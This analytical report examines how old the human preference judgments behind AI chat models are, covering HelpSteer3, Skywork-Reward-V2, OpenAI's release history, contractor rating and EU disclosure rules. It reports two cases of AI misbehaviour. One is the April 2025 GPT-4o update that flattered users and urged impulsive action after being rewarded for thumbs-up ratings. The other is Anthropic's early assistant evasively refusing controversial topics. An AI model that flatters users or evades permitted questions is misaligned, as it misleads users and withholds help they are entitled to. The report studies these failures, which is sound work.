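| HelpSteer3, the three English parts | 87.0 | 60.0 |
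| HelpSteer3, other languages only | 69.8 | 55.5 |

The older judgments supplied most of the gain, and on WildBench nearly all of it. One of the two newer reward models did worse than the older one. The comparison is imperfect because the older reward model also started from an earlier version of Llama, but it gives developers little reason to discard human judgments that are only a year old. Like Ai2's benchmarks, neither test measures whether the answers suit current opinion.

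### From HelpSteer to Nemotron

Nvidia uses this data in its own family of open models, Nemotron. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a generative reward model, which writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. The training data combined HelpSteer3, a subset of 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, and a "synthetic safety blend". The blend covers harmful requests, which the HelpSteer3 annotators had to skip, so the reward model learned to judge those from machine-made examples rather than the human comparisons it had for ordinary requests.

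Three months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reported that Nvidia had reused Nano's whole preference mixture, again with a generative reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The HelpSteer3 judgments were 12 to 19 months old by then. Any preferences that the reward model kept from Alibaba's training were also passed on to the new model, as may have happened in Olmo 3's delta learning.

During training, this reward model compares every pair of answers that the chat model writes to a prompt, or 120 comparisons for 16 answers. Nvidia also changed one preference by rule, giving a bonus to short answers that were good enough, much as Ai2 had filtered its pairs for length.

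### Is HelpSteer3 the exception to Lambert's rule?

Lambert wrote in 2026 that no open model had come with fully open human preference data and collection methods. In the same sentence, he named HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 as the largest recent human datasets released for models, so he knew of both when he made the claim.

HelpSteer3 is an almost fully open dataset. Nvidia published the instructions, the rating scale, the vendors' names, the annotators' countries and the rules for removing pairs. According to Nvidia's *HelpSteer 3*, the dataset's page in the company's catalog, each pair also comes with up to three individual scores and the annotators' reasons. In one example, three annotators compared two JavaScript programs and gave scores of −1, −3 and −2. The annotator who gave −1 thought the better program still needed some improvements.

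Only the vendors know some details of how the data was collected. Scale AI's annotators often chose "better", while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger verdicts, though the prompts for the other languages may also have been easier. Since Nvidia itself has to guess at the reason, outsiders cannot fully reconstruct the collection.

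Less of the chat models' preference data is public. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which Nvidia trained with its HelpSteer2 reward model, started from a Llama that Meta had already trained on preferences it has not released. Nemotron 3 Nano adds Arena votes and synthetic data to HelpSteer3. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), Nvidia promised to release all the data it has the right to redistribute, which may not be all of it.

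The best candidate for an exception to Lambert's statement is a reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Nvidia trained it from its own base model on HelpSteer2 and published both the ratings and the instructions. The statement is therefore too strong if it includes reward models, but it holds for chat models, which is presumably what Lambert meant.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: checking 40 million old pairs

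Skywork AI released its second generation of reward models in July 2025. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. They had first tried to generate new answers to the old prompts, as Ai2 does, but lacked the resources to do so at this scale.

The work began with a loop that combined human and machine judgment:

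1. Language models describe each pair, including how contested the question is and what a good answer should offer, and write a guideline for choosing between the two answers.
2. Human annotators check a small set of pairs against these descriptions, correct the descriptions where necessary and settle on a verdict. Liu and colleagues call the results gold labels.
3. AI judges label many more pairs. Each time, they see similar pairs with gold labels as examples. Their verdicts are the silver labels.
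4. A reward model learns from the silver labels, and the team tests it on the gold ones.
5. A program looks for unchecked pairs that resemble the reward model's mistakes, and the loop starts again.

The program fetches more pairs where the reward model is weak. If the model assigns the human choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, the program fetches eight similar pairs. Otherwise it fetches 8(1 − p), rounded up, which gives four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.95. After eight rounds, the team had covered roughly a million pairs.

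No human checked the other 39 million. A pair could keep its existing label without a new verdict if the best reward model so far gave that label a probability even just above 0.5. Otherwise, AI judges decided the label. A separate filter used a reward model trained only on the gold labels to find existing labels worth keeping.

The human part was small, but in a test on the first round, human checking raised the average score by 2.3 points, while filtering pairs with AI judges alone raised it by 0.1. Annotators improved the starting reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the answers, and by 3.2 when they also had the machine-written descriptions, a search engine and permission to consult other language models. Nvidia, by contrast, had forbidden its annotators to use language models.

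Help from language models makes the gold labels harder to date. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, wrote some of the descriptions, so at least part of the checking took place between April and July 2025 and is 17 to 20 months old in December 2026. But the annotators had to judge by criteria that language models had drafted. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves less room for minority preferences. It also leaves less room for annotators whose view of a good answer has changed since those models were trained.

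Skywork started with 80,000 pairs from its own 2024 dataset, which draws on HelpSteer2 among other sources. In the next stage it used Preference 700K, a mixture of eight datasets that includes HH-RLHF. The reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used was trained on the same mixture. Skywork's pool therefore includes judgments from 2022, much older than its checks, although the filters may have removed many of them.

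Having people judge old pairs again would reveal a change in norms, and Skywork came unusually close to doing this. Its pipeline rejected 14 million of the 40 million pairs. When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels of some rejected pairs and added them to the training data, the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the old labels were probably wrong by the standards of the benchmarks. This does not mean that opinions had changed, because Skywork used new criteria and the original labels may have been wrong from the start.

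### How a reward model passes on old judgments

Lambert notes that many new teams use AI feedback or an off-the-shelf reward model instead of collecting human preferences. Suppose a team uses Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to train a chat model in December 2026. The team gets millions of scores from that month, but each one applies what the reward model learned from people in February and March 2024, or from Llama's earlier training. The label age is therefore at least 33 months when the chat model is released.

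A reward model is also harder to update than a dataset. A team that downloads HelpSteer3 can read the pairs, remove those it disagrees with and add new ones. In a trained reward model, the old judgments are spread across billions of parameters, so the team cannot remove the ones from 2022. It can train the model further, but that requires new judgments.

Side effects pass to chat models in the same way. The reward model that Nvidia trained on the English parts of HelpSteer3 picked the better of two short answers 84.6 percent of the time, but only 59.8 percent when the worse answer was longer. Training a chat model with it therefore rewards long answers, whether or not users in 2026 want them.

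Teams that choose different reward models may still train on many of the same judgments. In November 2024, the top ten models on RewardBench had all used HelpSteer2. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

The following table shows how far the human judgments behind these models can be dated:

| Model | Human preferences | AI judges or synthetic preferences | Age of the human judgments in December 2026 |
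|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (June 2024) | HelpSteer2 ratings | None in HelpSteer2's labels | 33–34 months |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward (October 2024) | HelpSteer2 ratings and comparisons, added to a Llama chat model | None in HelpSteer2's labels | 33–34 months, with Meta's undated judgments underneath |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (July 2025) | Old public labels and new human checks | AI judges for most new verdicts | 17 months or more, possibly reaching back to 2022 |
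| Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) | HelpSteer3 and Arena votes | Synthetic safety data | 21–28 months for HelpSteer3, at least 12 for the votes |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (March 2026) | The same as Nano | The same as Nano | The same as Nano |

These dates do not apply to other open-weight families, such as Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Wang and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that RLHF had been an important part of training DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. Their statement is evidence that these models were trained on preference data, but it does not date that data.

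### What checkable answers leave to preference data

In newer models, only part of reinforcement learning uses preference data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a main stage in which the model practices many kinds of task whose results a program can check, followed by a stage for software engineering. RLHF comes after both, to improve instruction following, robustness and "overall interaction quality". By November 2026, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training with rewards that are checkable or graded by rubric (a list of criteria for marking an answer) had become a standard stage.

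The age of the reward hardly matters for a checkable task. A program that passed its tests in 2023 still passes them, unless the software around it has changed. But such a reward depends only on what is checked. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to an algebra problem and 12 are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.75. GRPO, the algorithm that Nvidia used for Nano, compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. Leaving aside a scaling step, every correct answer gets 0.25 and every wrong one −0.75, whether its tone is friendly or patronizing.

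The model's manner can still shift by accident, for instance if its blunt answers happen to be correct more often. Example answers, preference data and AI judges have to correct such a shift, because nothing in the reward does.

This division also exists within programming, although code is the classic checkable task. Nvidia told HelpSteer3's programming annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained on their judgments alone chose the correct program only 54.8 percent of the time on JudgeBench, which tests only correctness and where guessing would score 50 percent. The annotators' preferences and the automatic check evidently measure different things, and training a model only on the check would not reward it for writing code that people find easy to read.

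Rubrics can reward qualities that a program cannot check, including tone. They also change the human work from comparing answers to writing criteria. In the November 2026 experiments, researchers trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on tasks that experts had built for Surge AI, covering software, complex instructions, tool use, charts and business documents. Training on one of these datasets raised the model's score on a software engineering benchmark from 86.9 to 92.1 percent, with no new preference pairs. Because a judge can apply the same rubric to new answers for years, the relevant date for rubric-based rewards is when someone wrote the rubric.

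Contested topics are the hardest to cover by any of these methods. No program can check whether an answer about abortion or immigration is fair, and public preference data contains little on such topics. In Skywork's pool, language models classed only 6.2 percent of the pairs as highly controversial. AI judges working alone matched human verdicts 63 percent of the time on subjective questions and 75 percent on objective ones. With human-labeled examples to guide them, they matched 84 and 93 percent of the time. Developers of open models therefore still depend on a small supply of human judgments, or on AI judges that do worse without them, for the questions on which norms are most likely to change.

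## 2025 and 2026: what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have disclosed about new feedback

OpenAI continually receives new human judgments from its users, while developers of open models have few to work with. ChatGPT users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and by the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using the chatbot every week. That April, OpenAI began rolling out a model trained partly on these ratings, then began withdrawing it four days later. It went on to explain the failure in unusual detail. Anthropic and Google have disclosed much less about their users' feedback, so most of the evidence from these two years concerns OpenAI.

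### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, since its launch in May 2024. The post appeared on 2 May 2025, so these updates came about once every ten weeks. The faulty update is probably not among the five, because OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six general updates to GPT-4o up to and including that one.

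Each update involved new post-training. OpenAI's teams often tested many small changes separately, then combined them in a single model and evaluated it. The model went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which used several reward signals to score each answer it wrote. The signals covered, among other things, whether the answer was correct, safe and consistent with OpenAI's Model Spec, and whether users liked it. The model's eventual behavior depended on the signals and their weights.

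In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favor answers that agree with them. The update also included fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

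An invented example shows how a change of weights can do this. Suppose that training combines two signals into one reward,

R = (1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs signal,

where w is the weight of the thumbs. A user announces a plan to quit a secure job and sell scented candles. The main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a gushing one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With w at 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. With w at 0.5, the gushing answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The order flips at about 0.43, although nobody has changed their mind about flattery. OpenAI did not give the real weights in its account.

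A thumbs-up rates one answer on its own, so it is not a preference pair, but it is about as fresh as a human judgment can be. The user has usually just written the prompt, the answer comes from a model currently in use, and no rating instructions or AI judge introduce older standards. Bias is a bigger problem than age, though, because these ratings record how users feel right after reading an answer, and people like to hear that they are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar tendency among visitors to Chatbot Arena, who also judge answers to their own questions.

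In its first post on the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This is sensible, but it means the answers being judged may be older. To learn whether the advice about the candles served the user well, OpenAI might have to wait three months. The judgment would then be new, but the prompt and the answer would be three months old, and ChatGPT might already be running a different model.

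The episode gives only a rough idea of how quickly feedback can reach a deployed model. OpenAI did not say when users had given the ratings, and some may have been years old. But it had released the previous version on 27 March, 29 days earlier. A company that repeats its post-training this often can release a model trained on ratings that are only a few months old.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those that could affect a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response and released it. These A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings by flattering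 people could be expected to do well on that measure.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and ended the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see problems with the model's behavior. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This fixed the problem even though the restored model used older feedback, so the average age of the labels behind users' answers presumably rose. OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale in June 2025, when it withdrew a version of its reasoning model o4-mini after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags.

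OpenAI also noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before. Prompts collected in 2023 or early 2024 would include too few requests of this kind, so new prompts are worth having regardless of the value of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### How often ChatGPT's manner changes

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, so its release notes should show roughly how often the chatbot's behavior changes. The table covers launches of new everyday chat models and updates to how those models answer. It leaves out coding and reasoning models, changes to settings or the system prompt, and the rollback itself. Most dates come from the *Model Release Notes*. The date for GPT-5.5 Instant comes from Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), and the date for GPT-6 comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release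 notes*. The last date comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's notes.

| Date | Announced change | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | GPT-4o: newer knowledge, more emojis | |
| 27 March 2025 | GPT-4o: clearer and slightly shorter answers, fewer emojis | 57 |
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o: the sycophantic update | 29 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default | 104 |
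| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant: better support for people in distress | 57 |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant: more measured tone | 130 |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant: fewer caveats and dead ends | 21 |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant: fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | 13 |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes the default | 50 |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant: fewer overlong or bullet-heavy answers | 23 |
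| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 arrives in ordinary chat | 132 |
| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6 for free users: shorter and less flattering answers | 22 |

The median interval is 50 days and the mean is 58. The true figures are probably lower, because the notes omit the launches of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which both came during the 130-day gap. Counting them lowers the mean to 49 days. Paying users also got a new model during the 132-day gap in the summer of 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, became available to them on 9 July.

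An update does not prove that OpenAI used new preference data. In January 2026 the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt, which requires no training. When it does train a model, it may remove data rather than add it. In an August 2024 note on a GPT-4o update, OpenAI described its routine as "adding good data, removing bad data" and trying new research methods. It could also keep its old judgments and change only their weight in the reward, or reuse them with a different method, as it did for InstructGPT in 2022.

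OpenAI made GPT-4o use more emojis in January 2025 and fewer in March. In May 2026 it again promised fewer gratuitous emojis, Axios reported. The January update probably overshot and OpenAI corrected it, since public taste is unlikely to have reversed in the 57 days between the January and March changes. OpenAI may have made the correction with new ratings or by some simpler means.

OpenAI mentions people as a source in two entries. It says that mental health experts guided the October 2025 update and that the changes in GPT-5.3 Instant "directly" reflect user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. These are good signs that people's recent opinions influenced the models. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained on the experts' and users' judgments or had its staff read complaints and adjust the training. The second method would keep the norms just as current, but it would produce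 no new preference pairs.

People using ChatGPT on the same day may have models from different months, because OpenAI does not update everyone at once. The update of 29 October 2026 applied to people who were on the free and cheapest plans or not signed in. Subscribers to the more expensive plans received it only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limit, and their main GPT-6 model did not change. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant in May, subscribers could choose to keep it for another three months.

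How long OpenAI keeps a model in use also limits how old its judgments can get. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 21 months, until 13 February 2026. The notes list no change to its style after the rollback, so if the restored version was the one from March 2025, its judgments were at least ten months old by the end. GPT-4.5 was due for retirement 16 months after its launch. OpenAI is retiring newer models sooner. It removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October 2026, about five months after making its Instant version the default, and plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chat on 23 December, five and a half months after its launch.

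Retiring models quickly lowers label age only if their successors learned from newer judgments. The quick retirements also happen mainly in ChatGPT. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 there, it left them available through its API, which other companies use to build the models into their own products. A customer-service bot can keep using a model for months after OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT.

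### Project Lily

OpenAI also pays people to judge ChatGPT's answers. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation that the news site 404 Media published on 14 September, describes the work from internal instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts. Hundreds of contractors take part. Each chooses a task from a dashboard and completes three steps:

1. Read a real user's prompt, which can include the whole conversation.
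2. Summarize what the user seems to be asking for.
3. Rate and critique a set of answers that ChatGPT generated for the prompt.

One guide defines an excellent answer as one that shows an understanding of what the user intends, gives accurate help, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as if it were human. OpenAI sets these standards, and the contractors may not share them.

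The procedure avoids one weakness of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a contractor who reads about the candle business has no savings in it and gains nothing from praise for the plan. But contractors have to guess what the user wanted and will never learn how things turned out. Some tasks include a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which makes guessing easier.

Of the public evidence on commercial chat models since 2024, Cox's account comes closest to showing a full refresh. The prompts come from real ChatGPT users, the contractors' judgments are new, and the guides address sycophancy, a fault that had embarrassed OpenAI in April 2025. However, the account does not date the prompts or guides, give the number of ratings, or identify the models trained on them. Some of the ratings may be used to test models rather than train them. The contractors' work may have contributed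 to the less flattering GPT-6 that OpenAI released six weeks after the article, but OpenAI's announcement of that update did not mention them.

OpenAI told Cox that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information from conversations before contractors see them, and acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Contractors do not see usernames. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and pointed to a help page only after publication.

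Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, it does so for users who switch the setting on, and it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats. A third-party analysis, ConductAtlas' *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, adds that Google may train on conversations and feedback unless the user turns off the Gemini Apps Activity setting. All three companies were thus still paying attention to human judgment in 2026, but none of these statements includes an update schedule like the weekly one Anthropic published in 2022.

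The different settings also affect whose conversations the reviewers read. A company that asks people to opt in gets prompts from those willing to share them, who may have less to hide or more interest in AI than other users. A company that lets people opt out gets prompts from nearly everyone who never looks at the settings. New prompts from either group could differ from what the rest of the public asks.

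### When the human rater is a machine

A week after the first article, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* on three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. According to an internal document, such projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. The rules forbid them to use AI for the work, but some do, and two of the three said people had lost their jobs over it. One contractor admitted needing "a little boost" and shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

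Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Other contractors check the work for signs such as repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspicious speed. They are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or to tell the people they suspect which signs they found.

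These signs can expose a critique that a chatbot wrote, but a simple choice between two answers contains no writing to check. If a contractor asks a chatbot which answer is better, clicks on the one it picks and waits a few minutes before submitting, a reviewer has little to go on. The number of dismissals is therefore a poor measure of how many AI verdicts remain in the data.

Judgments copied from a chatbot make a dataset look newer than it is. If a contractor copied a chatbot's choice in September 2026, the records would show a human judgment from that month, but the preference would be the chatbot's and therefore older. If an OpenAI contractor copied ChatGPT, OpenAI would be paying human rates to train its next model on the current model's preferences. When Ai2 or Skywork use an AI judge, they at least name it and can correct for its biases.

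A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. In a comparison of two answers, a random click is right half the time, so if 4 percent of the clicks were random, only about 2 percent of the labels would be wrong. Deliberately bad choices do more harm because every one of them counts against the better answer. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. That is probably true of one rater, but evidently some recent ratings may have been made without any thought.

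### System cards and the knowledge cutoff

OpenAI publishes each major model with a system card, a report mainly about safety tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data in one sentence. OpenAI writes that it trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Another paragraph explains that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason before it answers. The passage gives no dates and doesn't mention human feedback or user data.

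OpenAI had disclosed a little more about GPT-5. Knowt's *GPT-5 System Card*, a set of study notes on the earlier document, lists user-generated content and human trainers' insights among the model's data sources. OpenAI's later, shorter description does not mean that it has given these up. In a summary prepared for the European Union a day before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI lists conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent, as possible training data, subject to users' settings. It also says that the company and its vendors "create data" to improve its models at a wide variety of tasks, which could include Project Lily but also many other things.

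The form also has separate questions about conversations with the new model and conversations with the company's other products. OpenAI answered no for the new model and yes for the other products. Any user ratings used in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra must therefore be ratings of earlier models' answers, which would not be on-policy even if they were only weeks old.

According to the summary, OpenAI's crawler collected web pages until about May 2026, but the latest date for any training data is 6 August. The data from the last two months or so must therefore have come from other sources, possibly user conversations, material from partners and vendors, or text written by other models. It may have included preference judgments. If the August date covers all the judgments, the newest ones in GPT-6 Astra are four months old in early December 2026, but the summary sets no limit on the age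 of the oldest.

A model's knowledge cutoff does not show how recent its preference data is. In January 2025 OpenAI moved GPT-4o's cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 and made the model use more emojis. In March it made the model use fewer, without announcing a new cutoff, so two versions with the same stated cutoff behaved differently. A developer can also train a model on this year's news while reusing its predecessor's preference pairs, so a model with recent knowledge may still reflect what raters preferred years earlier.

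A model can be updated without a change of name, so its name does not show which version is meant or how old it is. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant 23 days after launch, for example. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

### What California and the European Union require

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to disclose when they collected their training data. OpenAI's answer gives an open-ended period starting around 2018, which does not show how old its preference judgments are. The company could start or stop buying human ratings without having to change that answer.

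The European Union's rule is more useful because it applies to particular models. Providers have had to publish a summary of training content since 2 August 2025, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Providers of models that were on the market by then have until August 2027. The EU's AI Office has been able to check compliance since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

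The form comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which aims at a "common minimal baseline" of information. The only dates OpenAI's completed copy gives for training data are the latest collection date for the whole model and the period of web crawling. The sections on user data, synthetic data and other sources, which presumably cover users' thumbs-ups, AI judges' verdicts and contractors' ratings respectively, contain no dates.

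This is unsurprising given the law's purpose. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the summaries should make training data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. A novelist, for example, can use a summary to find out whether a company may have copied her books, but her claim doesn't depend on when a contractor last compared two of a model's answers.

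Developers have not always given the information that the form does request. When enforcement began, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, criticized the wording of several summaries. It counted Anthropic's statement that "some data was collected up to" a certain date as unclear language that only creates an impression of information. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, published a month later, uses almost the same wording: "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". Read literally, this allows other data to be newer. OpenAI probably means that none is, since the form asks for the latest date, but a plain date would have made that clear.

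One summary can also cover several models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated 2 July, applies to the whole Gemini 3 Pro family and refers readers to separate model cards for details of each member. Every later model in the family builds on Gemini 3 Pro. If Google trained a new member on fresh preference data but kept that base, the family's summary might look much the same. OpenAI likewise applies its disclosures to GPT-6 Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". It is unclear whether that includes GPT-6.2 Astra, which appeared in November 2026. If it does, a summary whose latest data come from August covers a model that OpenAI may have trained on preference judgments from the autumn.

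If OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra on new data that change the content of its summary, the six-monthly updates should produce a second version by early March 2027. A later collection date in that version would show that some of the training data was new, but not whether it consisted of contractors' ratings or, for example, computer code. The Commission could fix this by adding a line to the form that asks for the earliest and latest dates of the human and machine judgments used in post-training.

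## 2022 to 2026: changing the norms through written principles and AI judges

A developer can change a model's norms without asking people to compare more answers. It describes the behavior it wants in a document, has an AI judge compare answers by that document, and trains the model on the verdicts. To change a norm, it edits the document and runs the judge again. Outsiders would miss this kind of change even if developers published the date of every preference judgment. Anthropic and OpenAI both use written specifications in training and publish dated versions of them. The age of old human comparisons would hardly matter if these documents fully determined how a model behaves.

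### Constitutional AI

Anthropic developed its method partly because it no longer wanted the evasiveness that human comparisons had taught its models. Its assistant of early 2022 often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and a single objectionable question could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The task probably encouraged them to do so, because they judged only harm and an answer like "I can't answer that" is harmless. By December 2022, Anthropic wanted a model that turned down such requests but explained its objections. The usual approach was to write new instructions and collect new comparisons, but Bai and colleagues wanted to be able to change the objective without doing that.

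Training starts with example answers. A model that Anthropic has trained only to be helpful responds to a harmful prompt, such as a request for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. Following a written principle, the same model criticizes its answer and rewrites it. It does this four times for each prompt, with a principle picked at random each time, and a second model learns to imitate the rewritten answers. The preference stage follows:

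1. A program draws one of 16 principles at random. One of them tells the judge to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.
2. The model from the first stage writes two answers to a harmful prompt.
3. Another language model, the judge, receives the conversation, the principle and both answers as a multiple-choice question. The team records the probabilities it assigns to A and B.
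4. A reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, learns from these probabilities and from human comparisons about helpfulness. After that, the procedure is ordinary RLHF.

Suppose the judge puts 77 percent on answer A and 23 percent on B. The usual loss then becomes a weighted sum,

−[0.77 log σ(Δ) + 0.23 log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is A's score minus B's. The sum is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.77, which means a gap of about 1.2 between the scores. If the label simply recorded a win for A, training would keep pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the graded labels. When they let the judge reason in writing first, it usually ended up almost certain, so they forced its probabilities into the range from 40 to 60 percent. That limits the gap to log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Without the limit, the chat model learned to give more extreme answers.

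The judge produced 182,831 comparisons about harm, more than four times as many as Anthropic's crowdworkers had supplied by that April. The reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons, all about helpfulness. If Anthropic had rewritten its principles a year later and rerun the judge, 57 percent of the mixture would have had new labels. The mean label age would have been only about five months, even though the other 43 percent, which included every helpfulness label, would have been at least 12 months old.

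Crowdworkers judged the new model less harmful than one trained on the older human labels, and it was almost never evasive. However, Anthropic had told these workers to prefer the answer that explained itself when two were equally harmless, which Bai and colleagues think lowered the older approach's scores. The workers also came from a different company than the earlier ones. Even so, this is a documented case of a developer changing a norm while its older labels were still used to train models on the previous one.

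Models trained for too long became harsh with users or reassured them with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", so Anthropic also rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation. The answers seemed to improve, although nobody measured this. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and they thought a larger group should redevelop them.

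### Deliberative alignment

In Constitutional AI's preference stage, the chat model never reads the principles and learns about them only through scores. OpenAI's deliberative alignment puts the specification to work in the training examples themselves. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the method began with the observation that strong reasoning models answer more safely when they have the safety policy in front of them. But including a full policy in every conversation makes the input very long. Training is meant to remove the need for it:

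1. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the policy text. It works out which rules apply, reasons about them and answers.
2. The developer removes the policy text and keeps the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.
3. A model learns from these examples through SFT. Later, it should identify and apply the relevant rules without seeing them.

A hypothetical policy might let a model explain how locks work but not how to open a particular neighbor's door. A training example for that policy would contain the model's reasoning about the distinction as well as its answer. If the developer later relaxed the rule, the example would still state the old rule, which would make it easier to find than an outdated human comparison, which usually records only a choice. The developer would still have to look for outdated examples, generate replacements and train the model again.

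In OpenAI's original version of deliberative alignment, the model can learn from its own reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* instead uses a stronger model to teach a weaker one, and larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts. Two developers could therefore start from the same policy on the same day and train different norms into their models by using different teachers.

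### How often the texts change

In May 2024, OpenAI introduced the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Anthropic has trained Claude models with Constitutional AI since 2023. The table lists OpenAI's announced revisions to the Model Spec, then the two published generations of Anthropic's constitution.

| Document | Date | Time since the previous version | A norm it introduced or changed |
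|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | May 2024 | | First version; by default, the model should not try to change anyone's mind |
| | 12 February 2025 | About 9 months | More freedom to discuss controversial subjects |
| | 12 September 2025 | 212 days | Near safety limits, give what help is safe instead of a bare refusal |
| | 27 October 2025 | 45 days | Avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot |
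| | 18 December 2025 | 52 days | Extra safeguards for users aged 13 to 17 |
| | 18 August 2026 | 243 days | Clearer rules on false premises and on relationships with teenage users |
| | 29 October 2026 | 72 days | Support people's ability to choose for themselves; most style rules removed |
| Claude's constitution | 2023 | | A list of standalone principles |
| | 22 January 2026 | 2 to 3 years | Explanations replace most rules; supporting human oversight comes before ethics and helpfulness |

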